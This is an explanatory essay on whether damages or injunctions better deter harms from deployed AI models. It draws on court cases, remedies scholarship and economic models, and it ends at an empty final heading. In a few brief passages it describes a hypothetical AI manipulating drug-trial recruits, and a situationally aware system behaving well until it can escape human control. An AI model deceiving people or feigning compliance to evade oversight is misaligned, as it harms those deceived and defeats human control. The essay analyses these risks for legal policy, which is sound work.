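# Damages or Injunctions Against Harms from Deployed AI Models

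## What damages and injunctions are, and who can ask for them

A publicly released AI model can injure people by giving a user dangerous advice, spreading a falsehood about someone or helping a thief. The injured person can ask a court for a remedy against the developer, meaning the company that trained the model and controls its later versions. Damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay the person harmed. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Either can move a developer toward safety investment, meaning the expense, delay or lost use it accepts to reduce harm from its model. Damages make the developer pay for harm but let it decide how to respond, whereas with an injunction the court makes part of that decision. Lawyers and economists have argued for more than half a century about when each works better, mostly in cases involving factories, cars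 and patents.

### What each remedy does about one behavior

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after a chatbot "coached" him, as the Associated Press put it in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). If a court held a developer liable because its chatbot encouraged a distressed user to harm himself, damages would give the family money for their loss but would not require the developer to change the model. The developer might retrain the model anyway, since other families could sue too. It might also decide that an occasional payment costs less than a filter that annoys millions of users.

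An injunction would address the chatbot's behavior but would not compensate the family. A judge could order a change, letting the service run but requiring the developer to make the chatbot break off such conversations and refer the user to a crisis line. Or the judge could order a halt, barring the developer from offering the chatbot to minors at all.

Ordinary damages compensate the plaintiff for a loss. Bray (2018), in *Remedies, Meet Economics; Economics, Meet Remedies*, reports that most scholars of remedies think the main goal is to restore the plaintiff's "rightful position", where he would have been without the wrong, while economists tend to want awards that minimize the total cost of harm and precaution to society. The two goals can produce different sums, so an award that compensates a victim correctly may not give the developer the right incentive. Courts can add punitive damages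 to punish and deter, though American judges reduce them when they are excessive. Some statutes set a minimum sum per violation, which gives people with small or hard-to-prove losses a reason to sue. A defendant who breaches a statute may also have to pay the state a civil penalty, regardless of what any victim lost.

Injunctions differ mainly in their timing. A preliminary injunction, which Florida calls a temporary injunction, prevents harm while the case is pending. A permanent injunction follows a judgment, but the court can still modify or dissolve it as circumstances change. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. A court can order its removal, called abatement, and may make the defendant pay for the clean-up. Many cases settle before a court orders any of these remedies. A court or agency can then enter the settlement as a consent order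 and enforce it like any other order.

Courts enforce injunctions through contempt. If the developer disobeys, the plaintiff returns to the judge, who can fine the company until it complies, make it compensate the plaintiff, or punish it for disobeying. Bray notes that compensation for contempt can look much like damages, so injunctions and damages differ less sharply than they first appear to. An injunction is easier to enforce if its wording is specific. A judge can tell fairly easily whether a developer has added a crisis-line message to a chatbot, but it is harder to tell whether the developer has made the chatbot "safe". American courts are also supposed to avoid injunctions that merely tell a defendant to obey the law.

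To get a remedy, a plaintiff must first show that the developer is liable. The general rule is negligence, under which a developer pays only for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts judge reasonable care partly by statutes and industry practice. A developer that skips a safeguard its competitors use therefore gives the plaintiff good evidence. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts apply that rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and seldom add to the list. The law of defective products lies between the two. Under the common American test, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable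 risks and the lack of that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Whether a chatbot counts as a product was an open question when the paper was written.

They also doubt that damages are enough on their own. A plaintiff must trace her injury to the developer, and someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI model helped the thief. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. A judgment-proof developer, one unable to pay the full damages its conduct could cause, has little financial reason to guard against the part of a catastrophe that exceeds its assets.

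### The tests for an injunction

A plaintiff who proves liability and loss can normally expect damages. Judges have discretion over whether to grant an injunction, and the plaintiff has to argue for one separately.

The leading test for permanent injunctions comes from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case. A jury found that eBay had infringed MercExchange's patent on a kind of electronic marketplace. The trial judge refused an injunction, largely because MercExchange was willing to license its patents. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that courts should nearly always grant an injunction once infringement is found. The Supreme Court rejected both courts' reasoning. To get a permanent injunction, a plaintiff must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that remedies such as damages are inadequate to compensate for it, that the balance of hardships between the parties favors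 an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

In the chatbot case, the first two factors favor the plaintiff because a death is irreparable and money is not an adequate substitute. The other two depend on what she asks for. Requiring the chatbot to interrupt conversations about suicide would take the developer some engineering work and irritate some users. Ordering the developer to withdraw the chatbot would also take it away from everyone who uses it harmlessly, and a judge has to consider them. The eBay factors therefore tend to favor orders to change a system over orders to withdraw it.

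Justice Kennedy, who joined the *eBay* decision, warned that some firms hold patents only to collect license fees and use the threat of an injunction as a bargaining tool. When the patent covers one small component of a large product, such a firm can extract far more than the component is worth, and Kennedy thought damages might then be enough. Similarly, a plaintiff who could shut down a general-purpose model over one narrow behavior could demand a settlement that reflects the value of the whole service rather than the size of the harm.

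Harm can continue for years before a case reaches judgment, so plaintiffs ask for preliminary injunctions. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test for these in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. They argued that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement. The lower courts considered a "possibility" of irreparable harm sufficient and ordered the Navy, among other things, to shut off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, instead of the Navy's own limit of 200. The Supreme Court held that a possibility was not enough. A plaintiff must show that she is likely to win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that the balance of equities is in her favor, and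 that the order serves the public interest. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, would have kept a sliding scale, which lets a plaintiff with a very strong case get an injunction even when the harm is less certain.

The Navy won because the need for realistic training outweighed even a likely injury to the animals. The Court also objected that an order to stop training went well beyond the groups' legal claim, which was that the Navy owed the public a document. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff who complains that a chatbot gave no warning should expect an order to warn.

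### Why the injured user may be the wrong person to ask

The hardest obstacle for a private plaintiff in federal court is standing, the requirement of a personal stake in the remedy. On October 6, 1976, Los Angeles police officers stopped Adolph Lyons over a burned-out tail light. He did not resist, but an officer choked him until he blacked out, damaging his larynx. Lyons sued for damages and for an injunction against chokeholds except where an officer faced death or serious injury. The trial court granted a preliminary injunction.

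In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court by five votes to four, holding that Lyons could sue for damages over being choked by police but could not seek an injunction. An injunction required a "real and immediate" threat that he would be choked again, and his past injury did not establish one. He would have had to allege that he would meet the police again, and either that every officer always choked the people he stopped or that the city had ordered or authorized its officers to do so. The majority added that he also failed the ordinary test for an injunction, because damages were an adequate remedy if a second injury was unlikely.

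Justice Marshall wrote in dissent that at least 16 people had died since 1975 after Los Angeles officers used chokeholds. Because no living person could prove that he would be next, he argued, nobody could challenge the policy by injunction, and the city could continue it for as long as it was willing to pay for the injuries and deaths. But the city restricted the holds in May 1982, during a public controversy and while higher courts had suspended the injunction. The rule remains in use. When the Supreme Court lifted an injunction against immigration stops in Los Angeles in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, Justice Kavanaugh relied on *Lyons* to argue that the plaintiffs lacked standing. *Lyons, Remedies, and the Fourth Amendment in Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (Brett, 2026) disputes his reading of *Lyons*.

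A chatbot's victims are in much the same position as Lyons. A user who died cannot be injured again. A user who survived and deleted the app no longer faces the threat of injury that an injunction requires, and knowing the danger makes him less likely to be harmed again. Each can have a good claim for damages but no standing to demand a safer model for the next user. But if a model repeats the same falsehood about a person whenever somebody asks about him, the injury is continuing, and he has the personal stake that Lyons lacked.

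There are two ways around this obstacle. The first is to sue in state court. The standing rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which governs the federal courts, and the *Lyons* majority observed that state courts need not impose the same requirements. A state court may therefore consider an injunction that a federal court could not. The second is for a state attorney general to sue under a consumer-protection statute or over a public nuisance. The attorney general acts for the state and does not have to show that the chatbot will injure any particular person again, only that the statute authorizes an injunction and that the unlawful practice continues or is likely to resume. The drawback is that the decision to sue then belongs to an official with a limited staff and other priorities.

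### A cement plant and the price of an injunction

In the classic American case on choosing between damages and an injunction, Oscar Boomer and other neighbors of a large cement plant near Albany, New York, sued its owner over dirt, smoke and vibration. The trial judge found a nuisance and put the seven plaintiffs' total permanent loss at $185,000. That was about 0.4 percent of the more than $45 million the company had invested in the plant, which employed over 300 people.

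Under New York's settled rule, the size of that gap did not matter. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, had earlier enjoined a pulp mill worth more than a million dollars to protect one farmer downstream, refusing to weigh his small loss against the mill's large one. Damage of as little as $100 a year was enough for an injunction. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), the court's majority abandoned that rule. It directed the trial court to grant an injunction and to lift it once the company paid permanent damages covering past and future harm. It rejected an injunction that would take effect in 18 months unless the company had fixed the problem. The majority reasoned that no one company could invent better dust control on a deadline, and that when the time ran out a judge would find it hard to close one plant for a failing of the whole industry. It thought the risk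 of having to pay neighbors would itself be a "spur to research".

Judge Jasen, dissenting in part, thought that the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong". He argued that once the company had paid, it would have no further reason to clean up. He would have imposed the 18-month deadline. The company had already fitted the most modern equipment available, but Jasen thought it might still develop something better under pressure.

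Jasen's point about incentives is sound for permanent damages, because a polluter that has paid once for all future harm pays nothing more for later dust. Under the trial judge's original arrangement, the neighbors could have sued again as further damage accrued, so the polluter would have had to keep paying. Damages against an AI developer usually resemble that arrangement. An award to one injured user settles only that user's claim, and others can still sue, so the developer has a financial reason to fix the model for as long as it expects further claims to succeed.

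What happened next shows how uncertain a court-set price can be. Most of the plaintiffs settled, but the Kinley family, who owned a dairy farm, did not. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1972), a judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is the state's trial court, awarded the Kinleys $175,000, nearly as much as the first trial had found for all seven plaintiffs together. The company's experts had valued the farm, free of dust, at $140,000 and $210,000, while the family's expert valued it at $420,500. His figure rose to $918,900 when he estimated what the company would have to pay an owner who did not want to sell.

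The company also testified that it had spent $1.6 million on cleaner fuel, a spray system and new dust collectors, more than eight times the original estimate of the neighbors' loss. The neighbors testified that conditions had not changed. The judge did not determine why the company had spent the money. The company had faced the threat of closure, the prospect of damages and a state policy against air pollution at the same time, so we cannot tell from *Boomer* which of them prompted the spending.

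### Property rules and liability rules

Most economists still discuss cases like *Boomer* (1970) using terms from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). In this framework, the law first decides who has an entitlement, for example whether a neighbor is entitled to clean air or a factory is entitled to pollute. It then decides how to protect that entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a price that a court or other public body sets. The law can also make the entitlement inalienable, which means that nobody may sell it.

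New York's old law gave the neighbors in Boomer a property rule. Once they had an injunction, each could refuse any offer, and the company would have been willing to pay up to what closure would cost it. The new law gave them a liability rule, and the Court of Appeals left the trial court free to keep the earlier figure of $185,000 or set a new price. The Kinleys tried to collect the property-rule price under a liability rule with their figure of $918,900, which the judge rejected as highly speculative.

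Calabresi and Melamed's main argument for liability rules is that bargaining can fail. They imagine a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values his parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to turn the tract into a park. The park is worth $10 million and the land $8 million, so a sale would benefit everyone. But each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the $2 million surplus, and if enough of them do, there is no park. Under a liability rule, the town can take the land at a price that a public body sets, so owners can't block the park by holding out.

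Accidents make bargaining harder still. Under a property rule, anyone who did something risky would have to find every potential victim in advance and buy permission to injure them. No developer could negotiate separately with each person its model might harm. This is a strong reason to make damages the ordinary remedy, but the public body that sets the price may set it too low. An owner who values his land at $12,000 for sentimental reasons gets only $10,000 if his neighbors' parcels sell for that much.

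Bray, a specialist in remedies, thinks that the scheme misdescribes injunctions almost completely. In Calabresi and Melamed's account, an injunction follows automatically from a right, remains in force until the parties bargain it away and requires little from the state. In practice, judges have discretion over whether to grant an injunction, and they revise injunctions and must supervise them. Bray also denies that *Boomer* was an innovation, because judges had long refused to close smelters on which a town depended. Damages are also not quite the fixed price that the scheme suggests, since various doctrines increase the award against a defendant who knowingly keeps injuring people and paying for it.

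These corrections matter for incentives because a developer deciding how much to spend on safety does not know which rule will protect its users. It might have to pay damages of an uncertain amount or obey an injunction whose terms a judge has yet to write. The distinction between property and liability rules still identifies whether the developer could continue as before if it were willing to pay.

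### Harms that money does not cure

Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025) argue in *Law of Private Remedies in the Governance of AI* that private law is poorly suited to AI because it is built around one wrongdoer, one victim and a sum of money that sets things right. A single act by an AI system can affect many people at once, and money cannot remedy some wrongs. They want remedies that are designed from a social perspective and do not depend on payment.

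Calabresi and Melamed support them on valuation, accepting that some harms have no acceptable objective measure. For those harms, courts have no price to use under a liability rule, so the law must either tolerate the harm or forbid the conduct. When many people are harmed, class actions and other group suits already offer a partial answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) points out that some AI injuries show up only in group statistics. A model that screens job applicants may treat one group slightly worse, though no single applicant can prove that this is why they weren't hired. In a group suit, the applicants can prove the pattern and get a remedy for it.

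The usual explanation is that courts favor money because they only have to order it once, while an injunction may need years of supervision, especially if it requires the defendant to do something. The *Boomer* majority expected the company to ask for repeated extensions, and doubted that judges were equipped to make policy on air pollution. A judge who orders a change to an AI model takes on a similar burden. Someone has to test the model over many conversations to know whether the developer has complied, and may have to repeat the tests when a new version comes out.

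Courts' preference for damages over injunctions is weaker in practice than the adequate-remedy rule implies. Bray observes that plaintiffs have little difficulty showing that damages are inadequate, and that judges use the language of adequacy as shorthand for a range of considerations. The burden of supervising an injunction is a natural one. In the chatbot case, the argument that money is not enough rests on the danger to future users. No court can undo the first death, but an order might prevent a second. Yet under *Lyons* the bereaved family, who have the best evidence and the strongest reason to sue, are poorly placed to ask a federal court for that order.

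### Remedies in current AI statutes

Legislatures can change who may seek which remedies, and California has done so for companion chatbots. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to take precautions for suicidal users. Anyone injured by a violation may sue for an injunction, damages of at least $1,000 per violation, and attorney's fees. These remedies add to those available under other laws. A plaintiff in a California court can seek damages and an injunction in one suit, but in federal court *Lyons* would still require a threat of future injury for the injunction.

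In September 2026 California added SB 1119, or "Adam's Law". Operators must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists SB 243's remedies as existing law.

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, and the law gives users injured by a model no claim.

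The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation, including for medically recognized psychological harm, without proving fault. The directive provides only for compensation; the power to restrict a model comes from the separate EU AI Act. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal counterpart, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and let both injured people and attorneys general sue developers.

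| Law | Status | Who can seek money | Who can seek an injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Injured person: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Injured person |
| California SB 53 | In force | Attorney general: civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No provision for one against an unsafe model |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Injured person: compensation without proof of fault | No provision |
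| US AI LEAD Act | Bill, not law | Injured person: damages; attorneys general: civil penalties | Attorneys general |

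## Economic models of paying for harm and being ordered to stop

Economists usually model an accident as the result of a company's choice. The company compares the cost of reducing a risk with what it expects to pay if it does nothing. A legal remedy changes that expected payment, so economists can use the model to work out whether the remedy would lead the company to take a precaution, and whether the precaution is worth its cost.

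A hypothetical chatbot has one harmful behavior, which causes $10 million of expected harm a year (the average over many possible years). The developer can eliminate the behavior for $4 million a year, counting engineering work and the loss of users annoyed by the new safeguards. Apart from the harm, the service is worth $50 million a year, and we assume for now that the developer collects all of that value. Economists would call the fix efficient because it costs less than the harm it prevents.

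### When most victims never collect

If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would make a $4 million fix to avoid $10 million in damages, even without a court order.

Suppose that only one harm in five leads to payment. The other victims never connect their injury with the model, cannot prove the connection or do not sue. The developer's expected liability falls to $2 million, so it saves money by leaving the behavior unchanged. Each victim who sues still receives full compensation, so a judge could not tell from any single case that the awards are too low to deter.

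The standard economic answer is to multiply the award. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The right multiplier is one divided by the probability of paying, so a developer with a one-in-five chance of paying should face a multiplier of five. A victim who lost $1 million would receive $5 million, and the developer's expected liability would again equal the $10 million of harm. A multiplier of three would induce the $4 million fix but not a $9 million fix, which would also be worth making. With a multiplier of ten, the developer would spend up to $20 million to prevent $10 million of harm.

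American courts do not award punitive damages on this basis. They require intentional or morally reprehensible conduct. In *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, Calandrillo (2010) finds no justification for this requirement. He would impose punitive damages for ordinary conduct too if the defendant had escaped liability before, even by luck. He also warns that enormous awards for merely offensive conduct can deter too much and raise prices. This matters for AI because a developer may escape most claims simply because its victims can't trace their injuries. It has behaved no worse than a developer whose victims all sue, so a court applying the usual legal test has no reason to multiply the award. The court would also need to know that only one victim in five collects, but a plaintiff normally has evidence only of her own injury.

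An injunction does not depend on that fraction. If one victim wins an order to change the chatbot, the developer also has to fix it for the four who would never have sued.

### When the fix costs more than the harm

If the fix costs $12 million instead of $4 million, a developer that faces full damages will pay the $10 million each year and keep operating without the fix. Judge Jasen objected to this result in *Boomer*, but most economists would accept it, because the fix would cost $2 million more than the harm it prevents. An order to make the fix would waste that $2 million, and an order to stop would destroy a service worth $50 million to prevent $10 million of harm.

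The table shows the yearly value of the service, in millions of dollars, after subtracting the remaining harm and the cost of any fix.

| Remedy | Fix costs $4 million | Fix costs $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Full damages | 46 | 40 |
| Damages for one harm in five | 40 | 40 |
| Order to change | 46 | 38 |
| Order to halt, with no way to lift it | 0 | 0 |

The order in the last row is harsher than many real orders would be. If the judge would lift the halt once the developer fixed the chatbot, the developer would make the fix, and the halt would cost little more than an order to change. The two sides might also bargain. If one plaintiff suffered all the harm, she should accept anything above $10 million a year to let the service run unfixed, and the developer should offer up to $12 million to avoid the fix. But evidence from real cases casts doubt on whether people who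 have just fought a lawsuit will make a deal. Bargaining is even harder with thousands of users, any of whom could hold out, and an attorney general who wins an order on the public's behalf is not supposed to give it up in exchange for money.

When the judge is unsure of the facts, an order to change is much less risky than a halt. Compared with doing nothing, it gains $6 million if the fix is cheap and loses $2 million if the fix is expensive. A judge without an effective damages remedy should therefore order the change if the chance that the fix is cheap is greater than one in four. A permanent halt would make sense only if no acceptable fix existed and the harm exceeded the service's full value of $50 million.

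### What the court has to know

The best-known economic case for damages concerns courts with limited information. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, compare liability rules, under which a company may cause harm if it pays, with property rules, under which it needs the victim's consent. They count many forms of regulation as property rules and treat pollution taxes much like damages. They conclude that liability rules do better for some important kinds of harm to outsiders, even if courts have only limited information about the harm. If damages are right on average, the company can use what it knows about its own costs to decide whether to prevent the harm. A judge needs to know both the cost of the fix and the size of the harm to choose the right order.

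The chatbot example illustrates their argument. Suppose the fix is equally likely to cost $4 million or $12 million, and only the developer knows which. The harm is equally likely to be $6 million or $14 million, whatever the fix costs, and nobody knows which. The court sets damages at the average harm, $10 million. Half the time the developer makes the $4 million fix, and half the time it leaves in place harm that averages $10 million, so society loses $7 million on average. If the judge instead orders the fix in every case, the average loss is the fix's average cost, $8 million. Damages therefore lead to a smaller average loss, even though the court's estimate of the harm is off by $4 million every time.

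The result reverses when awards are systematically too low. If only one victim in five collects, the developer never makes the fix and the average loss is $10 million, so the order to change does better. The developer's decision changes when 40 percent of the harm leads to payment, because expected liability then equals the cost of the cheaper fix. In this example, damages have no effect below that level and the same effect as full damages just above it. An award can therefore be inaccurate without changing the developer's decision, as long as expected liability stays above the cost of the fix.

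Shavell accepts an exception of this kind. A footnote in his *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) discusses noise, a harm for which the company could usually afford to pay. It says that an injunction may be the desirable way to control noise if legal doctrine keeps damages too low and cannot be changed. The same reasoning should apply to AI harms for which the law provides little or no compensation. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of damage to the information environment, which is hard to describe as anyone's physical injury or property loss.

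Henry Smith, a property scholar, makes a more general case against relying on courts' estimates in *Property and Property Rules* (2004). An owner often knows things about the value of her property that she could not prove to a judge. If others need her consent, she can use that knowledge, and the court only has to establish who owns what. If they can instead take the property and pay damages, a court has to value each use, and people will look for property that courts undervalue.

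Smith's point about selection weakens the claim that damages need only be right on average. Suppose a model has two harmful behaviors, each of which causes $10 million of harm and would cost $8 million to fix. Courts award $15 million for one and $5 million for the other, perhaps because physical injury is easier to prove than distress. The average award is correct, but the developer will fix the first behavior and leave the second.

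His defense fits some AI disputes better than others. A developer that copies a person's voice or photographs has taken something the person could have licensed, and requiring consent is practical. Requiring consent is not practical when a chatbot gives a stranger dangerous advice, which is closer to a road accident. Kaplow and Shavell make a similar distinction to explain why the law generally protects possessions with property rules but often uses liability rules for pollution and car accidents.

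### When the developer cannot pay

The example so far assumes the developer has enough money to pay. Now suppose the $10 million of expected harm comes from a 1 percent chance each year of a single $1 billion loss. A developer with $200 million in assets can lose no more than those assets, so its expected liability is 1 percent of $200 million, or $2 million, and it will not spend $4 million on the fix.

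This is the judgment-proof problem, which economists usually trace to Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. He used the same two sums for an electric utility, worth $200 million, whose nuclear plant could cause $1 billion of harm. In his model, a company chooses a level of care, x, measured by its cost. Care reduces the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident causes a loss, L. The efficient level of care minimizes the total

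x + p(x)L,

which happens where the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. If the company's assets, y, are smaller than L, then under strict liability a company that is neutral toward risk minimizes x + p(x)y instead. It stops spending too early, and if it has few enough assets it takes no care at all. It may also enter a business that it should stay out of. If our chatbot were worth only $5 million a year and had no fix, its $10 million of expected harm would make it a bad idea, but a developer facing $2 million of expected liability would launch it anyway.

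Shavell found that negligence suffers less from this problem than strict liability does. If the $4 million fix only halves the chance of disaster, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it is still worth making because it prevents $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the fix halves the developer's expected payment, which saves $4 million only if the developer has at least $800 million in assets. Under negligence, the fix frees the developer from liability altogether, so $400 million in assets is enough, provided the court would treat the missing fix as a failure to take reasonable care. However, negligence gives careful companies no reason to consider whether they should offer the service at all.

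Multiplying the award does not help a victim whose injurer cannot pay the original award. If a court raised the $1 billion claim to $5 billion, the developer would still lose only $200 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize earlier writers for treating escaping a lawsuit and being unable to pay as the same thing. Large developers may be able to pay for individual injuries but not for a catastrophe, while a small company can run out of money in an ordinary privacy case, as the facial-recognition firm Clearview AI did.

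A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $10 million a year, and $8 million of that would pay for losses the developer would never bear itself. Legislatures can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for car owners. If the insurer can verify the fix, it will reduce the premium by the $10 million of expected harm that the fix prevents, and the developer will make the fix. If the insurer cannot verify the fix, the developer pays the same premium either way and no longer has its own $200 million at stake, so compulsory insurance can reduce care. An insurer could probably test whether a chatbot refers suicidal users to a crisis line, but it would have more trouble judging how carefully the developer chose its training data.

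A legislature could instead admit only companies with enough assets. Shavell objects that such a rule excludes too many companies. For example, a chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of harm but have an expected harm of only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would keep out operators who are willing to pay for that expected harm. Shavell reached the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Courts can also hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which helps if the parent has its own money and can control the subsidiary's actions.

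### Before or after the harm

A judge who orders a developer to fix a chatbot acts somewhat like a safety regulator, so economic work on liability and regulation bears on the choice between damages and injunctions. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a suit, and what each method costs to administer.

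A developer can see its own costs and how people use its model, and no judge has that information at the start of a case. This usually favors damages. But developers' understanding is also limited. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. Shavell's argument depends on the developer knowing more than the court, and a lawsuit narrows that gap. After an injury, the court can read the conversation that led to it and hear experts on possible safeguards. A public authority might know more than the developer about a particular danger, for example if it had tested several companies' models for it, and could then act early or tell the developer.

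The next two factors, whether the developer can pay and whether victims can trace the harm to its model, depend on the harm. A large developer could pay for the death of one user, and the chat log would identify its model, so damages can work reasonably well. They work less well for thefts that victims cannot trace to the model. If a criminal uses the model to cut off a city's power, the victims may learn the cause, but the developer may be unable to pay.

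Damages normally have lower administrative costs than injunctions because courts hear a case only when someone has been hurt, and most dangerous behavior hurts nobody. Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they examined dangerous behavior instead of the accidents it causes. This advantage is weaker for a deployed model because the same behavior can injure many people in much the same way. Courts would have to examine that behavior again in each damages suit, whereas one injunction could stop it everywhere, although someone would then have to check that the developer complied.

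Because the factors rarely all support the same method, Shavell favors combining liability and regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* assumes that the regulator knows too little about the risk and that injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Under these assumptions, either method can do better than the other, but using both is generally best.

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, added the question of when the law should intervene, which he developed further in 2003. The state can prevent an act, punish it whether or not it causes harm, or wait for harm and make the injurer pay. For an AI model, these would mean refusing permission to release it, fining a developer for releasing it without a safeguard, and awarding damages to an injured user. An injunction against a deployed model usually comes after the first injury and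 before the next. The court can therefore learn from the first injury, which makes it less likely to forbid something harmless.

Acting before the harm has a large advantage over damages when a company has few assets. Damages alone will induce the developer to make the $4 million fix only if it has $400 million to lose, because it expects to pay only once in a hundred years. If a fine for leaving out the fix is sure to be imposed, it need only be slightly more than $4 million. The threat of contempt works the same way if the court can tell whether the developer has obeyed the injunction. Shavell gives the example of a firm that neglects a holding pool of toxic waste and could not pay for the damage if it leaked. An injunction may make the firm repair the pool when the prospect of damages would not.

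Timing also affects who should ask for the order. Shavell thinks that private injunctions suit dangers that ordinary people can recognize, such as vicious dogs and foul smells, and that public inspectors are better for dangers that take expertise or access to detect, such as a flaw in a nuclear plant. A user can recognize that a chatbot is encouraging self-harm but cannot inspect a developer's unpublished safety tests. Shavell's explanation fits the law reasonably well, though he calls much of it "frankly conjectural" and does not test it against data.

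### Punitive damages for catastrophes that did not happen

Damages cannot cover the largest possible harms. If an AI system killed a million people, its developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the deaths, and if the system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way to make developers pay for such risks in advance.

Weil's proposal in *Your AI Breaks It?* has two parts. The first is to apply strict liability to the development of frontier AI, treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity like blasting with dynamite. Weil thinks negligence is too narrow because courts ask only whether a company took established precautions. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that had done all the standard tests would probably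 escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would fail.

The second part is punitive damages for near misses. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but their injuries show that the system will deceive people in ways its makers did not intend, and a more capable system might do far worse. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company took.

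In the worked example, the developer with $200 million expects to pay $2 million a year for a risk that costs society $10 million, so it ignores the other $8 million. Suppose there are ten near misses for every catastrophe, which means a 10 percent chance of one each year. If the court awards $80 million in punitive damages for each near miss, the developer's expected payments rise by $8 million a year, and it makes the fix. But if near misses are only as common as catastrophes, each award would have to be $800 million, which the developer cannot pay. With fewer than four near misses per catastrophe, the developer could not pay an award large enough to make up the whole $8 million.

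Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable amount if there are 1,000 warning shots for each catastrophe, but are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks if there are only ten. If warning shots turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring AI models to be approved before release, as new drugs are.

Weil does not resolve a related problem with near misses. A developer can avoid the punitive damages by training its model not to make small, visible mistakes, even if the larger danger remains. In the example, that would remove $8 million of the developer's $10 million in expected payments without preventing the catastrophe. Weil notes that a system aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Punitive damages for near misses would do little about such a system, because it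 would give no warning.

Weil calls punitive damages a well-established tool, but courts normally use them to punish bad conduct, and he wants developers to pay for risk even when they have followed every accepted practice. Legislation could allow this, but courts would still have to estimate how likely and how large a catastrophe would have been. Weil wants technical researchers to help with those estimates. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts also typically refuse to impose strict liability on the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has a weaker claim to that protection than one that has released the model for anyone to download.

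Critics could also object that heavy liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that if a system's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for both. That reply assumes they receive most of the benefits. Suppose our developer earns only $8 million of the $50 million its service is worth, with the rest going to users and others who do not pay for it. If the fix costs $12 million and full damages are $10 million, the developer closes the service, and damages have caused the same loss as an order to halt. Schwartzstein and Shleifer study innovation whose benefits to society exceed the innovator's return. They favor setting safety standards in advance and reducing, or in some cases removing, liability for firms that meet them.

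Ball makes a similar proposal for AI. Private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and certification would protect them from tort liability when customers misused their models. Weil would object that meeting the best available standard may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. He thinks a developer may sometimes have to hold a model back until the science improves, and he wants the developer to face the full cost of the risk when deciding whether to release it.

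He makes a similar reply about nuclear power, where Congress capped liability in 1957. He thinks regulators know how to make a reactor safe but could not write equivalent rules for frontier AI short of banning models above a certain capability. The same problem affects injunctions, because a judge can order a change only if somebody can say what the developer should do. If no adequate fix exists, the judge must choose between ordering a halt and awarding damages, and with damages the developer decides whether the service is worth the risk.

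Weil thinks that even with liability, developers would spend too little on safety research that benefits their competitors. Some might move to countries with weaker laws, and victims often could not sue over harms with long and complicated causes.

### From the models to a real developer

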